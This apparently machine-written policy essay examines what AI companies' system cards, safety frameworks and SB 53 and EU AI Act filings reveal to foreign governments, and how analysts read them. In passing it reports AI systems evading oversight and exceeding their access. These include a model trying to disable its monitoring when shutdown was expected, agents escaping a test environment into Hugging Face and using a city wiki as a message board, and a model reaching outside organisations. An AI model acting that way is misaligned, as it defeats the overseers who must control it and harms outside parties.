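# What commercial AI transparency already reveals to foreign governments

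## What AI companies publish and why foreign governments read it

Commercial AI transparency is the practice of AI companies disclosing what their models can do, how they tested them for dangerous abilities and which safeguards they apply. Most of this material concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models near the limit of current capability. Companies started the practice voluntarily, and California, New York and the European Union have since made parts of it mandatory. Companies publish much of the material on public websites, where anyone, including foreign governments, can read it.

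Foreign ministries have good reason to read what AI companies publish. Companies build nearly all of the leading models in the United States and China, so a company's account of its own product is also evidence about the country. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), lists 95 notable models for 2025. Industry produced 87 of them, and universities working alone produced one. American institutions contributed to 50 and Chinese institutions to 30; OpenAI accounted for 19 and Alibaba for 11. The dataset is hand-picked rather than exhaustive, but the proportions are lopsided enough that this hardly matters.

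Governments and their advisers do infer a country's capabilities from those of its companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the program with which DeepMind, a Google subsidiary, reached superhuman strength at Go. Those researchers treated the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power. American analysts reason the same way about China. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and argues that the Communist Party erases the boundaries between state, military and private sector. Procurement data give some support to the claim about the military and the private sector. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, studied 338 suppliers of AI-related goods and services to the Chinese military, and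 close to three-quarters reported no state ownership.

Company documents are good evidence of what AI capabilities exist inside a country's borders, but whether the state can use those capabilities is a separate question. Patell and Guest warn that a rival may overestimate how closely Washington and its AI companies are tied. Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, raises the opposite possibility, that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use a powerful system built by a private American laboratory.

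### The basic documents

The oldest of the documents is the system card, also called a model card, which a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its tests, abilities, risks and safeguards. It was first meant to help users and people whom a model's errors might harm. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages giving a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. It included examples for a program that detected smiles in photographs and another that flagged toxic comments. The smile detector's card would have held little interest for a defense ministry, but the subject matter has since changed a good deal. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model reported that, in a test where the model was led to expect a shutdown, it tried to disable the mechanism monitoring it in 5% of cases.

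Safety researchers wanted developers to commit in advance to a safety framework, a published set of rules for deciding when a model is dangerous and what safeguards it then needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most frameworks use thresholds. Anthropic's, for example, set one at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction, and a higher one where it could substantially advance the weapons program of a moderately resourced state. When a company announces that a model has crossed a threshold, it does so in terms that foreign officials already use.

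The frameworks spread through a diplomatic pledge made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies each promised to publish one. The UK government, which announced the pledge with South Korea, stressed that the signatories included both American and Chinese companies. In December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, nine of them from American-owned companies and none from a Chinese one, although the Chinese developer Zhipu had signed the pledge.

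These texts are of limited use to a foreign reader. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the same number of frameworks, found the commitments so vague that they make a company's decisions hard to predict. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. The texts also change, so an analyst who relies on a threshold has to check that it is still in force. According to METR's *Published company policies*, an index of versions, Anthropic's framework went from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.3 in May 2026. Version 3.4 has since come out.

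Legislators added two more types. The first is the transparency report, which California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires when a developer deploys a frontier model. It puts the model's abilities, intended uses and assessed risks on the public record, and a system card can serve as one. The second is the regulator-only filing, which goes to a public authority and need not go to anyone else, so officials can see information that would be unsafe or commercially damaging to publish. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, or within twenty-four hours if the public is in imminent danger, and that the office also receives summaries of their risk assessments.

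The Seoul pledge had already allowed for this second, private channel. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, lets companies withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or expose sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, but calls on them to share those details with trusted actors such as their home governments. Under the EU AI Act, however, American companies make private disclosures to a foreign authority.

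### The public case for publishing

None of these documents was written to inform a rival state. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of their purpose. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned it in September 2024, the same month he vetoed an earlier and stricter AI safety bill. Its argument starts from the premise that developers know far more about their models than anyone who must live with the consequences, much as energy companies once had insights into climate change that they did not fully share with policymakers. A 2024 index used throughout the report gave the major developers an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects once in use.

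The report argues that better information would help a government buy AI carefully, design rules that fit what companies actually do, and focus its limited enforcement on the worst conduct. It also favors publication over private reporting in many cases, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm. Companies benefit too if visible safety practices turn competition into what the report calls a race to the top.

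Bommasani and colleagues' discussion of the drawbacks of transparency matters more to foreign readers. They argue that developers can publish general facts about a model's risks without harm, especially when other models have shown the same risks, but should be careful with specific vulnerabilities and first warn whoever can fix them. On trade secrets, they argue that a company loses little or nothing by publishing what its competitors already know.

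Bommasani and colleagues' test of harmless publication is sound for commerce but applies only partly to states, because it concerns commercial competitors. Rival laboratories in the same city hire one another's staff, so they may know a great deal that a foreign government does not, though the government may also learn things through spies that the laboratories don't know. Bommasani and colleagues do list the national security risks of disclosure among the factors that a scheme of independent assessment should consider.

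### Why a state might want its rival to know

A government may want a rival to understand its AI because fear of that AI could lead the rival to attack. If one government suspects that another is close to an AI powerful enough to let its owner dominate everyone else, it may prefer to attack the project while it still can. Mueller calls this a preventive attack and stresses that the progress it aims to stop may be "real or imagined". The targets he lists include data centers, chip factories, power supplies and researchers, and the means range from open missile strikes to untraceable sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar escalation that starts with cyberattacks and the poisoning of models.

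Patell and Guest put the rival's choice into a small model. Let *c* be what a preventive war would cost the rival, and *V* what it would lose if the leading state used its AI to crush it. Let *p* be the chance, in the rival's eyes, that a leader which is restrained today turns aggressive once it has the advantage. The rival holds back only if the expected loss from waiting is no greater than the cost of war:

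*p* × *V* ≤ *c*, or equivalently *p* ≤ *c* / *V*.

If defeat would be ten times as bad as war, the rival waits as long as it puts the chance of aggression at one in ten or less. In the model, the decisive advantage is certain to arrive. In practice, a rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible or that the leader is on course to get it, and each doubt further lowers the rival's expected loss from waiting. Patell and Guest think reassurance is feasible because the leading state only has to keep that expected loss low enough that attacking doesn't look better, which it can do without winning the rival's trust.

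Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the volume that includes Mueller's, argues that the main danger lies in the long, uncertain period before the most powerful systems arrive, when governments may misjudge each other's abilities. Credible disclosure can help correct those misjudgments. The Treaty on Open Skies set a precedent by letting states fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory to gain confidence about military activities there.

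Strategists who disagree about threatening sabotage still see a use for transparency. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, expects states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. It argues that these threats give each side leverage to demand inspections, so that it doesn't have to rely on espionage alone and can avoid attacking data centers that only run consumer services. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, rejects the threats because he expects them to produce a hair-trigger standoff in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid intensity. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and use transparency to support the promise. He acknowledges that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to be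 enough.

How much weight the reassurance motive deserves depends on how likely preventive war is, and Patell and Guest note that estimates vary dramatically. Disclosure also reassures a rival only when the truth is less alarming than what the rival fears, and if the lead is real, an honest system card confirms it. Any hidden lead would most likely be in models that a company uses internally and has not released, and system cards are a poor guide to those.

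### Why it might prefer silence

Mueller observes that openness about a technology may both ease a rival's suspicions and increase its ability to attack. He also describes a Chinese strategy of letting the Americans do the expensive pioneering, following closely behind, and putting the technology to work faster than they do, which would make a preventive attack pointless. Any published detail about what worked saves a government following this strategy time and money, and it gets the rest through espionage. Reassuring such a government would not benefit the United States, because it was never going to strike.

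Disclosure can also show attackers what to target. Mueller recommends concealment as one defense, because an attacker who does not know where an AI facility is or how it works will struggle to damage it. An account of which safeguards failed in testing similarly helps someone trying to defeat them.

These opposed motives lead to two claims about corporate openness. The first is that it reduces how much a government gives away when it makes further disclosures of its own. If a company has already published that its model finds unknown flaws in software, its government gives away little by confirming to a rival that the country has such a model. The second is that corporate openness provokes restriction, because officials see how much the rival can learn or take and limit what companies may share. Both can be true. In the same example, the company's publication might also persuade the government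 to control what the company releases next. If such controls lasted long enough, the public information would become outdated, and confirming what the country has would again give away more.

### Documents, access, weights and methods

Either claim is easy to misjudge if "openness" covers everything that leaves a company. A government's ban on exporting a model is not evidence that it worries about the model's system card. A rival may obtain four quite different things.

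A developer's documents shape what a rival believes about a model, but they contain only the tests and results the developer chose to include, and a rival that has only the documents cannot rerun those tests. A rival with access to the model, through a website or a paid programming interface, can ask its own questions and compare the answers with the published results. It can also attempt distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs to copy the original's abilities. The developer keeps some control because it can watch for suspicious use and close accounts. This kind of access was the most common form of release in 2025, covering 45 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted.

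A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its behavior. Whoever has them can run the model on private machines, study it, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's count include measures to protect weights from theft. Some companies deliberately release their weights. The Chinese developers in *Red Lines* offer highly capable systems as open-weight models, so an American agency can download and test them itself, though not any model that a developer keeps closed. Chinese agencies studying the leading American models depend far more on documents and on whatever access they can get. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, open weights and transparency are not the same thing, although developers of open-weight models have on average disclosed more about how they built them.

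Methods are the know-how for making the next model: the training code, the selection of data, the order of the steps and the failed experiments. Open weights show a model's size and design but little about these methods. For a country trying to catch up, methods may be worth more than any single model, and companies guard them more closely than anything else. Mitchell and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a model card should not require anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 were released without their training code and only four with fully open code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training time for several of their largest systems.

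## Sorting legal disclosures by who receives them

What a foreign government learns from a disclosure law depends on who receives the disclosure. Any government can read a public website. A filing with a regulator goes to that regulator's government, and other governments have to ask for it or steal it. Information for business customers falls somewhere in between, because a developer with thousands of customers can't keep close track of who reads what it sends them.

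The regulators that matter most here are California's Office of Emergency Services, which is domestic for an American developer, and the European Commission's AI Office, which is foreign. For Mistral, a French developer, the AI Office is the domestic regulator and the California office is the foreign one. The table sorts what an American company has to produce under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and the EU AI Act. The last row comes from the EU's Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act.

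| What the developer produces | Source of the duty | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, with reasons for any material change | SB 53 | The public |
| Transparency report on each newly deployed model | SB 53 | The public |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | SB 53 | Home regulator |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | SB 53 | Home regulator; the public gets anonymized totals from 2027 |
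| Notice that a model passes 10^25 training operations | EU AI Act | Foreign regulator; the public gets a list of models |
| Technical file on design, training and testing (Annex XI) | EU AI Act | Foreign regulators, on request |
| Information for building on the model (Annex XII) | EU AI Act | Business customers |
| Summary of training data | EU AI Act | The public |
| Reports of serious incidents | EU AI Act | Foreign regulator |
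| Full safety framework and model report | EU Code of Practice | Foreign regulator; the public gets a summary in some cases |

### What California puts in public view

SB 53 requires anyone who trains a frontier model to publish some basic facts about it when deploying it, but most of the law applies only to "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

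A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it (1) draws on national and international standards, (2) sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, (3) applies safeguards based on those assessments, (4) reviews the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, (5) uses third parties to check its work, (6) updates the framework, (7) protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, (8) responds to critical safety incidents, (9) makes sure its staff follow the process, and (10) manages the risks of internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

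Most of this is procedure and reveals little about capability, but changes to a framework can reveal more. A developer that materially alters its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. If it adds a stricter tier of safeguards, it has to explain why, and the true reason may be that it expects a much stronger model.

The law requires little technical detail in a transparency report. Every frontier developer must list its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps it took to follow its framework. The statute doesn't require benchmark scores, a parameter count, the amount of computing used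 or an account of the training, so much of the content of a long system card is voluntary. A company could cut its cards down to a few pages, redact those on grounds that include national security, and still comply.

A large developer has to summarize only its results on "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines narrowly. The model must contribute materially to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover a model's skill at planning supply convoys or sorting satellite images, even though an army might find it useful.

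The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". If the Pentagon lawfully uses a model in a cyber operation, SB 53 does not require the developer to assess the resulting harm as a catastrophic risk. A foreign reader who finds no mention of military use in a California document therefore cannot tell whether there is any. Under a separate clause, no provision of the act applies where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a secrecy term in a defense contract could override a duty to publish.

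The law gives foreign readers some reason to trust what developers disclose. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, and California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for such a company, but a public lawsuit over a false safety claim would harm it more than the fine.

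### What stays in Sacramento

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to a third party, and sharing the model with an outsider mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. A company can therefore keep a model off the public record for as long as it uses the model only internally.

California covers this gap with private reports. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets and communicates in writing, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. These summaries are probably the SB 53 documents that a rival government would most like to read, because they concern models that nobody outside the company can test. They may reveal little, though, because the statute requires only a summary and sets no minimum length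 or level of detail.

The office must restrict these reports to staff with a specific need to know their contents and take all necessary precautions against unauthorized access. The legislature also exempted them from the California Public Records Act, along with reports of critical safety incidents and reports from employees who warn of danger. Without the exemption, a foreign government might have obtained them by having someone file a records request.

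The federal government has no automatic right to the internal-use summaries either. SB 53 lets the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services forward incident reports and employee reports to the federal government after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and national security, but that clause does not mention the summaries. The "home regulator" in the table is a state emergency agency, so American intelligence officials may not know what it knows.

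Incident reports go to more recipients but cover a narrower subject. Urgent reports, due within twenty-four hours, go to an appropriate authority, such as the police. Unauthorized access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under this wording, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading American model and no one was harmed, the developer would not have to file an incident report with California. Starting in January 2027, the office will publish anonymized, aggregated figures each year on the incidents it has reviewed.

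New York's RAISE Act changes little for a foreign reader because it closely resembles SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers seventy-two hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 gives them fifteen days. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and that office will publish an annual report.

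### What Brussels can ask for

The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). So when OpenAI or Anthropic files a confidential document in Brussels, an American company is disclosing information to a foreign government. The recipient is an ally and, strictly, the executive of a union of twenty-seven states. But the information has still left the United States, and the Act's disclosure articles don't entitle the US government to a copy.

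The European Commission can learn about a powerful model while it is still in training. Under *Article 51*, a page in the Commission's online edition of the Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Such a model counts as one with systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could do, and its developer takes on extra duties. *Article 52*, from the same online edition, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of it becoming known that it will. Developers can know this early because training a large model takes considerable planning and companies allocate the computing power in advance, according to *Recital 112*, part of the Act's preamble as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The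 Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

The technical file is much more detailed. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires each developer to keep one and to give it to the AI Office and member states' national authorities on request. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists its contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the computing power, time and energy used in training, and the amount and origin of the training data. For a model with systemic risk, the developer also includes evaluation results and, where applicable, a detailed description of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

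The file thus contains the figures that the largest American laboratories have stopped publishing. It also describes the training techniques and the main design choices, with the reasoning behind them. A developer trying to catch up would know from this outline which approaches a leading laboratory chose and why, though the outline can't replace the training code or the engineers.

The Act requires a company to have the file ready but to hand it over only "on request", so in practice a European authority has just the parts it has asked for.

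Business customers get less information. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, a company that intends to build a product on someone else's model is entitled to know, among other things, the model's architecture, its number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data. Computing power, energy and test results are not on the list. Article 53 makes the whole duty subject to the protection of trade secrets, so a developer that considers its parameter count a secret can argue for withholding it. If that argument fails, every firm in Europe that builds a chatbot on the model could get the number.

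The public gets a summary of the training data, which is of modest use to a defense ministry. The summary follows a template from the AI Office. According to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), it lists the main data collections and explains the other sources, partly so that copyright holders can exercise their rights.

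The Code of Practice adds the documents most similar to California's. A company that signs its chapter on safety and security gives the AI Office its full safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. The company has to publish summaries of these only if, and only as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a summary of a model report if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or safer. Since SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework anyway, European law adds little to the public record about American companies and mainly gives the AI Office information about them privately.

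Two exclusions limit that view. The defense exclusion, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, covers AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A model sold to both banks and armies does not qualify, and the documentation duties for general-purpose models apply to the model itself. An American developer therefore can't withhold its documentation on the grounds that the Pentagon is also a customer. A model built solely for the Pentagon and never offered in Europe would fall outside the Act. Cases in between are harder, and a contributor to the legal blog Verfassungsblog notes that it is difficult to tell national security from public security.

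The other exclusion, for research, exempts development work done before a model's release, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. But a company can fall under the Act without selling access to a model, because the Commission's *General FAQ* extends the rules to models used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. It is unclear whether this covers an unreleased model that writes much of the code for a company's paid products, and the answer is important to a foreign regulator.

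### The first requests for information

Companies had been sending information to the AI Office for a year before it gained the power to compel answers on August 2, 2026. They did so through what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on August 24. That date fits an August 26 interview, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Some accounts give a later date, probably because outlets such as Boursorama, in *IA :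 après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), did not report the news until September 1.

Reports usually put the number of recipients at more than thirty, and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, places them in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv's more exact account says that more than thirty companies received questions about copyright, while an unstated number of developers, including some of the most advanced, separately received questions about security. The usual figure is therefore a poor guide to how many companies had to explain how they protect their models.

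Virkkunen said the Commission asked how companies secure their models, digitally and physically, against theft by people or by an AI. A candid answer to that question would help someone trying to steal a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

OpenAI and Anthropic were the most obvious companies to receive a request. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organizations. In September, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the requests had gone mainly to firms not already in informal talks with the AI Office, and that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic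 had received one. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that both had, along with several Chinese companies (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). The AI Office had judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

In a further round of questions in November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which concerns capability as much as safety.

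Both companies have replied, but their answers are not public. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and could open formal proceedings that month or in January. The companies have good reason to answer fully because, as Cornelißen explains, the Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply as well as for breaking the underlying rules. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in sales, that is $300 million, three hundred times California's maximum for a single violation.

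The two systems can also treat the same incident differently. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission after its agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Because no one died or was injured, SB 53 would count such an episode as a critical safety incident only if the model had deceived its developer to escape monitoring, and in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The Commission may well have a formal report about an American company that California had no right to demand.

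The reach of such claims is disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, because testing looks like exempt research. Stanciuc reports the opposing view, from people familiar with the Commission's plans, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission's case succeeds, a foreign regulator will be able to demand an account of what happens inside American laboratories before release. Otherwise, much of what Europe can see will begin at product launch.

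Chinese companies that offer models in Europe must prepare the same documents as American ones, except that a developer of a free and open-source model need not keep the technical file unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission therefore has a legal right to confidential information from companies in both of the leading AI powers, but it cannot take that information at face value. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, European civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies say about computing power and test results.

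### How well the files are protected from other states

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* requires the officials who hold these files to request only strictly necessary data, keep trade secrets confidential, put "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" in place, and delete the data when they no longer need it. It sets no technical standard, so the wording might allow anything from an ordinary office system with good passwords to an isolated network with armed guards.

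The same article lets the Commission and the member states exchange confidential information, where necessary, with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement with those regulators that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Britain or Japan could plausibly qualify. The article gives the developer's home government no say and doesn't rule out any country by name, although the Commission seems unlikely to make such an arrangement with Beijing.

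Theft is the more likely route, and every additional copy makes it easier. The AI Office and national authorities can both request the technical file. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, which may be a small private firm, to keep a copy available to the authorities. A foreign intelligence service needs to break into only one of these organizations. It may be able to get the customers' package without breaking in, by setting up a European software company, announcing that it intends to build on the model, and asking for the package. The only obstacles would be the developer's contract and its claim of trade secrecy.

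The Act has stricter rules for some documents held by European police and immigration authorities. When one of these authorities develops its own high-risk AI system, Article 78 keeps the technical documentation on the authority's premises and allows only inspectors with the appropriate security clearance to see it. The article has no such rule for the file on an American frontier model, although that file would matter far more to a rival's military planners. Unless the AI Office chooses to apply a similar rule, a cautious official in Washington would assume that a determined intelligence service can eventually read whatever Brussels has requested.

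## Reading a system card for national capability

An analyst reads a system card to infer from a company's test results what AI in the company's home country can do. Most mistakes come from stating a result more firmly than the test supports, so it helps to label each statement as a minimum, an estimate or unknown. A minimum is something the model has already done. If it broke into a test network, it can break into networks of that kind, and perhaps into harder ones. An estimate rests on somebody's judgment, a small sample or an assumption about how a test carries over to real work, and it needs a range or at least a reason for doubt. Everything else is unknown, including why a model failed most of the tests it failed. It may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or unclear instructions.

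Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is a good worked example because it is detailed, at well over 200 pages, and describes a model the public could not use. Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of partners, mostly organizations that maintain important software, and only for defensive cybersecurity. A foreign ministry outside that group could not check the results itself.

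### Which model, and since when

The card is dated April 7, 2026, but Anthropic gave its staff an early version of the model on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems. The capability therefore existed in the United States at least six weeks before outsiders could read about it. That figure applies only to this model, and it doesn't show how far ahead unreleased models are.

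OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, gives no such date in its section on internal deployment, but an analyst can estimate one. OpenAI writes that it tightened its controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that soon afterwards it judged that Astra might reach the highest cyber level in its safety framework. So well before its release, Astra must have been far enough along for OpenAI to make that judgment.

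The reader next needs to know which version the company tested. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview and on a "helpful-only" version, without the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, and reported the highest score. That score is the right one for judging national capability, because a home government might be given such a version and a thief could strip the safeguards out. Scores for the newer models need more careful reading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations, with Fable carrying extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Most of the scores on the product page Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* are Fable's, with the safeguards on, but the page gives Mythos's scores for cybersecurity and protein design. On a test of scientific research tasks, the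 two score almost the same, 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos.

An analyst should also save a dated copy, because companies edit cards after publishing them. Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card within a day. OpenAI changed Astra's results on a set of health questions nearly three weeks after release, because it had misconfigured the test.

### Cyberattack tests

The most impressive-looking number in the Mythos Preview card, a perfect score on the public hacking benchmark Cybench, is one of the least useful. Anthropic ran 35 of the benchmark's 40 challenges ten times each, and the model solved all of them every time. A perfect score sets a minimum for the model's ability but doesn't show how far the model exceeds it, which is why Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough. CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real open-source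 software from a general description of each, can still show some improvement. Mythos Preview's success rate was 83%, up from 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous flagship.

A more realistic test used the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had already found a set of crashes in version 147, and Anthropic asked each model to turn one into an attack that runs the attacker's code. Opus 4.6 could exploit one bug, unreliably. Mythos Preview exploited four, and almost always picked the two most promising bugs whichever crash it started from. But Anthropic ran the test without the browser's process sandbox, the barrier that confines an attack to one part of the program, and Mozilla had already fixed the bugs. A ministry can conclude that, at a minimum, an American company has a model that reliably turns known browser flaws into attack code when some defenses are missing, but the test doesn't show that the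 model could take over a diplomat's laptop.

Outside testers tried the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. It was the first model to complete an attack on a simulated corporate network that would have taken an expert more than ten hours. Anthropic concludes that the model can attack at least small company networks on its own if their security is weak. The ranges had no active defenders, and the card contains no evidence about the other work an intelligence service would have to do in a real operation, which includes choosing targets, staying hidden for months and using what it found.

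Mythos Preview failed on a range that simulated industrial control equipment, but that should not reassure a government worried about its power grid. The testers capped how much text the model could process, and its performance was still improving when it reached the cap. They described their results as lower bounds, so it is unknown whether the model can attack industrial systems.

The finding closest to real operations concerns ordinary software. Anthropic reports that the model, working largely on its own, found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and in many cases wrote working exploits for them. Intelligence agencies collect this kind of flaw. Until the vendors fix these flaws, a foreign ministry that runs the same products has to assume that a private American company knows ways into its computers.

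Comparisons between models from the same company are fairly reliable. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 High in cybersecurity, one level below the top, because it could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its successor was the first model the company rated Critical, the top level. Given suitable tools and access, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. At Anthropic, the score on the CyScenarioBench benchmark rose from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 to 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 in about ten weeks.

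Comparisons between companies are much weaker. The same row gives 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but Anthropic notes in a footnote that each laboratory's scores come from different tasks, so the row doesn't provide a clear American ranking. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 100% on another test, ExploitBench, but a perfect score can't be used to rank models either.

Thresholds are no easier to compare. Anthropic lists its conclusions about Mythos Preview under four headings: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models and automated research. None covers cyberattack, and the company states that its decision to withhold the model did not follow from its safety framework. An analyst who looked only for crossed thresholds would have missed the model's most important ability, cyberattack, in April, and might have dated the arrival of such abilities to September,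 when OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical.

### Biological and chemical weapons tests

Biology results are harder to interpret because people do much of the judging. Anthropic had more than a dozen experts explore catastrophic scenarios with the model and grade its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the model offered nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, and a 4 meant it offered insight that few experts in the world could. The median grade was 2, for specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a meaningful sign that a model has reached its lower weapons threshold. It would want at least a third of the experts to give a 4 before drawing the same conclusion about the higher threshold.

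In a separate trial, biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had up to sixteen hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Graders checked for eighteen critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, against 6.6 for the ten who used Opus 4.6. Users of Opus 4.5, the older model, had averaged 5.6, fewer than users of its successor. The Opus 4.5 users had spread their sixteen hours over four days instead of three, and all the groups were small, so a gap of one or two failures between models supports at most an estimate of how their capabilities differ.

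These trials are about individuals and small teams. A state weapons laboratory already employs the specialists that such people lack, so the card offers only indirect evidence about how much the model would help one. Experts found that the model compressed weeks of reading across several fields into a single session, but that it tended to propose over-complicated plans and was overconfident. A ministry might estimate that the model would save a state laboratory time on reading and planning. It is unknown whether the model would shorten a weapons program, and the card contains no evidence about whether the United States has one.

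Only one of the biology results compares the model with a national workforce. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, had tested 57 leading specialists from the American labor market on predicting and designing RNA sequences. Mythos Preview's average result was in the top quarter of that group on both tasks, though below the best human. The sequences were unpublished, so the model could not have memorized the answers. For a ministry interested in industrial biotechnology, this result gives a more useful minimum estimate of the model's capability than any of the weapons results.

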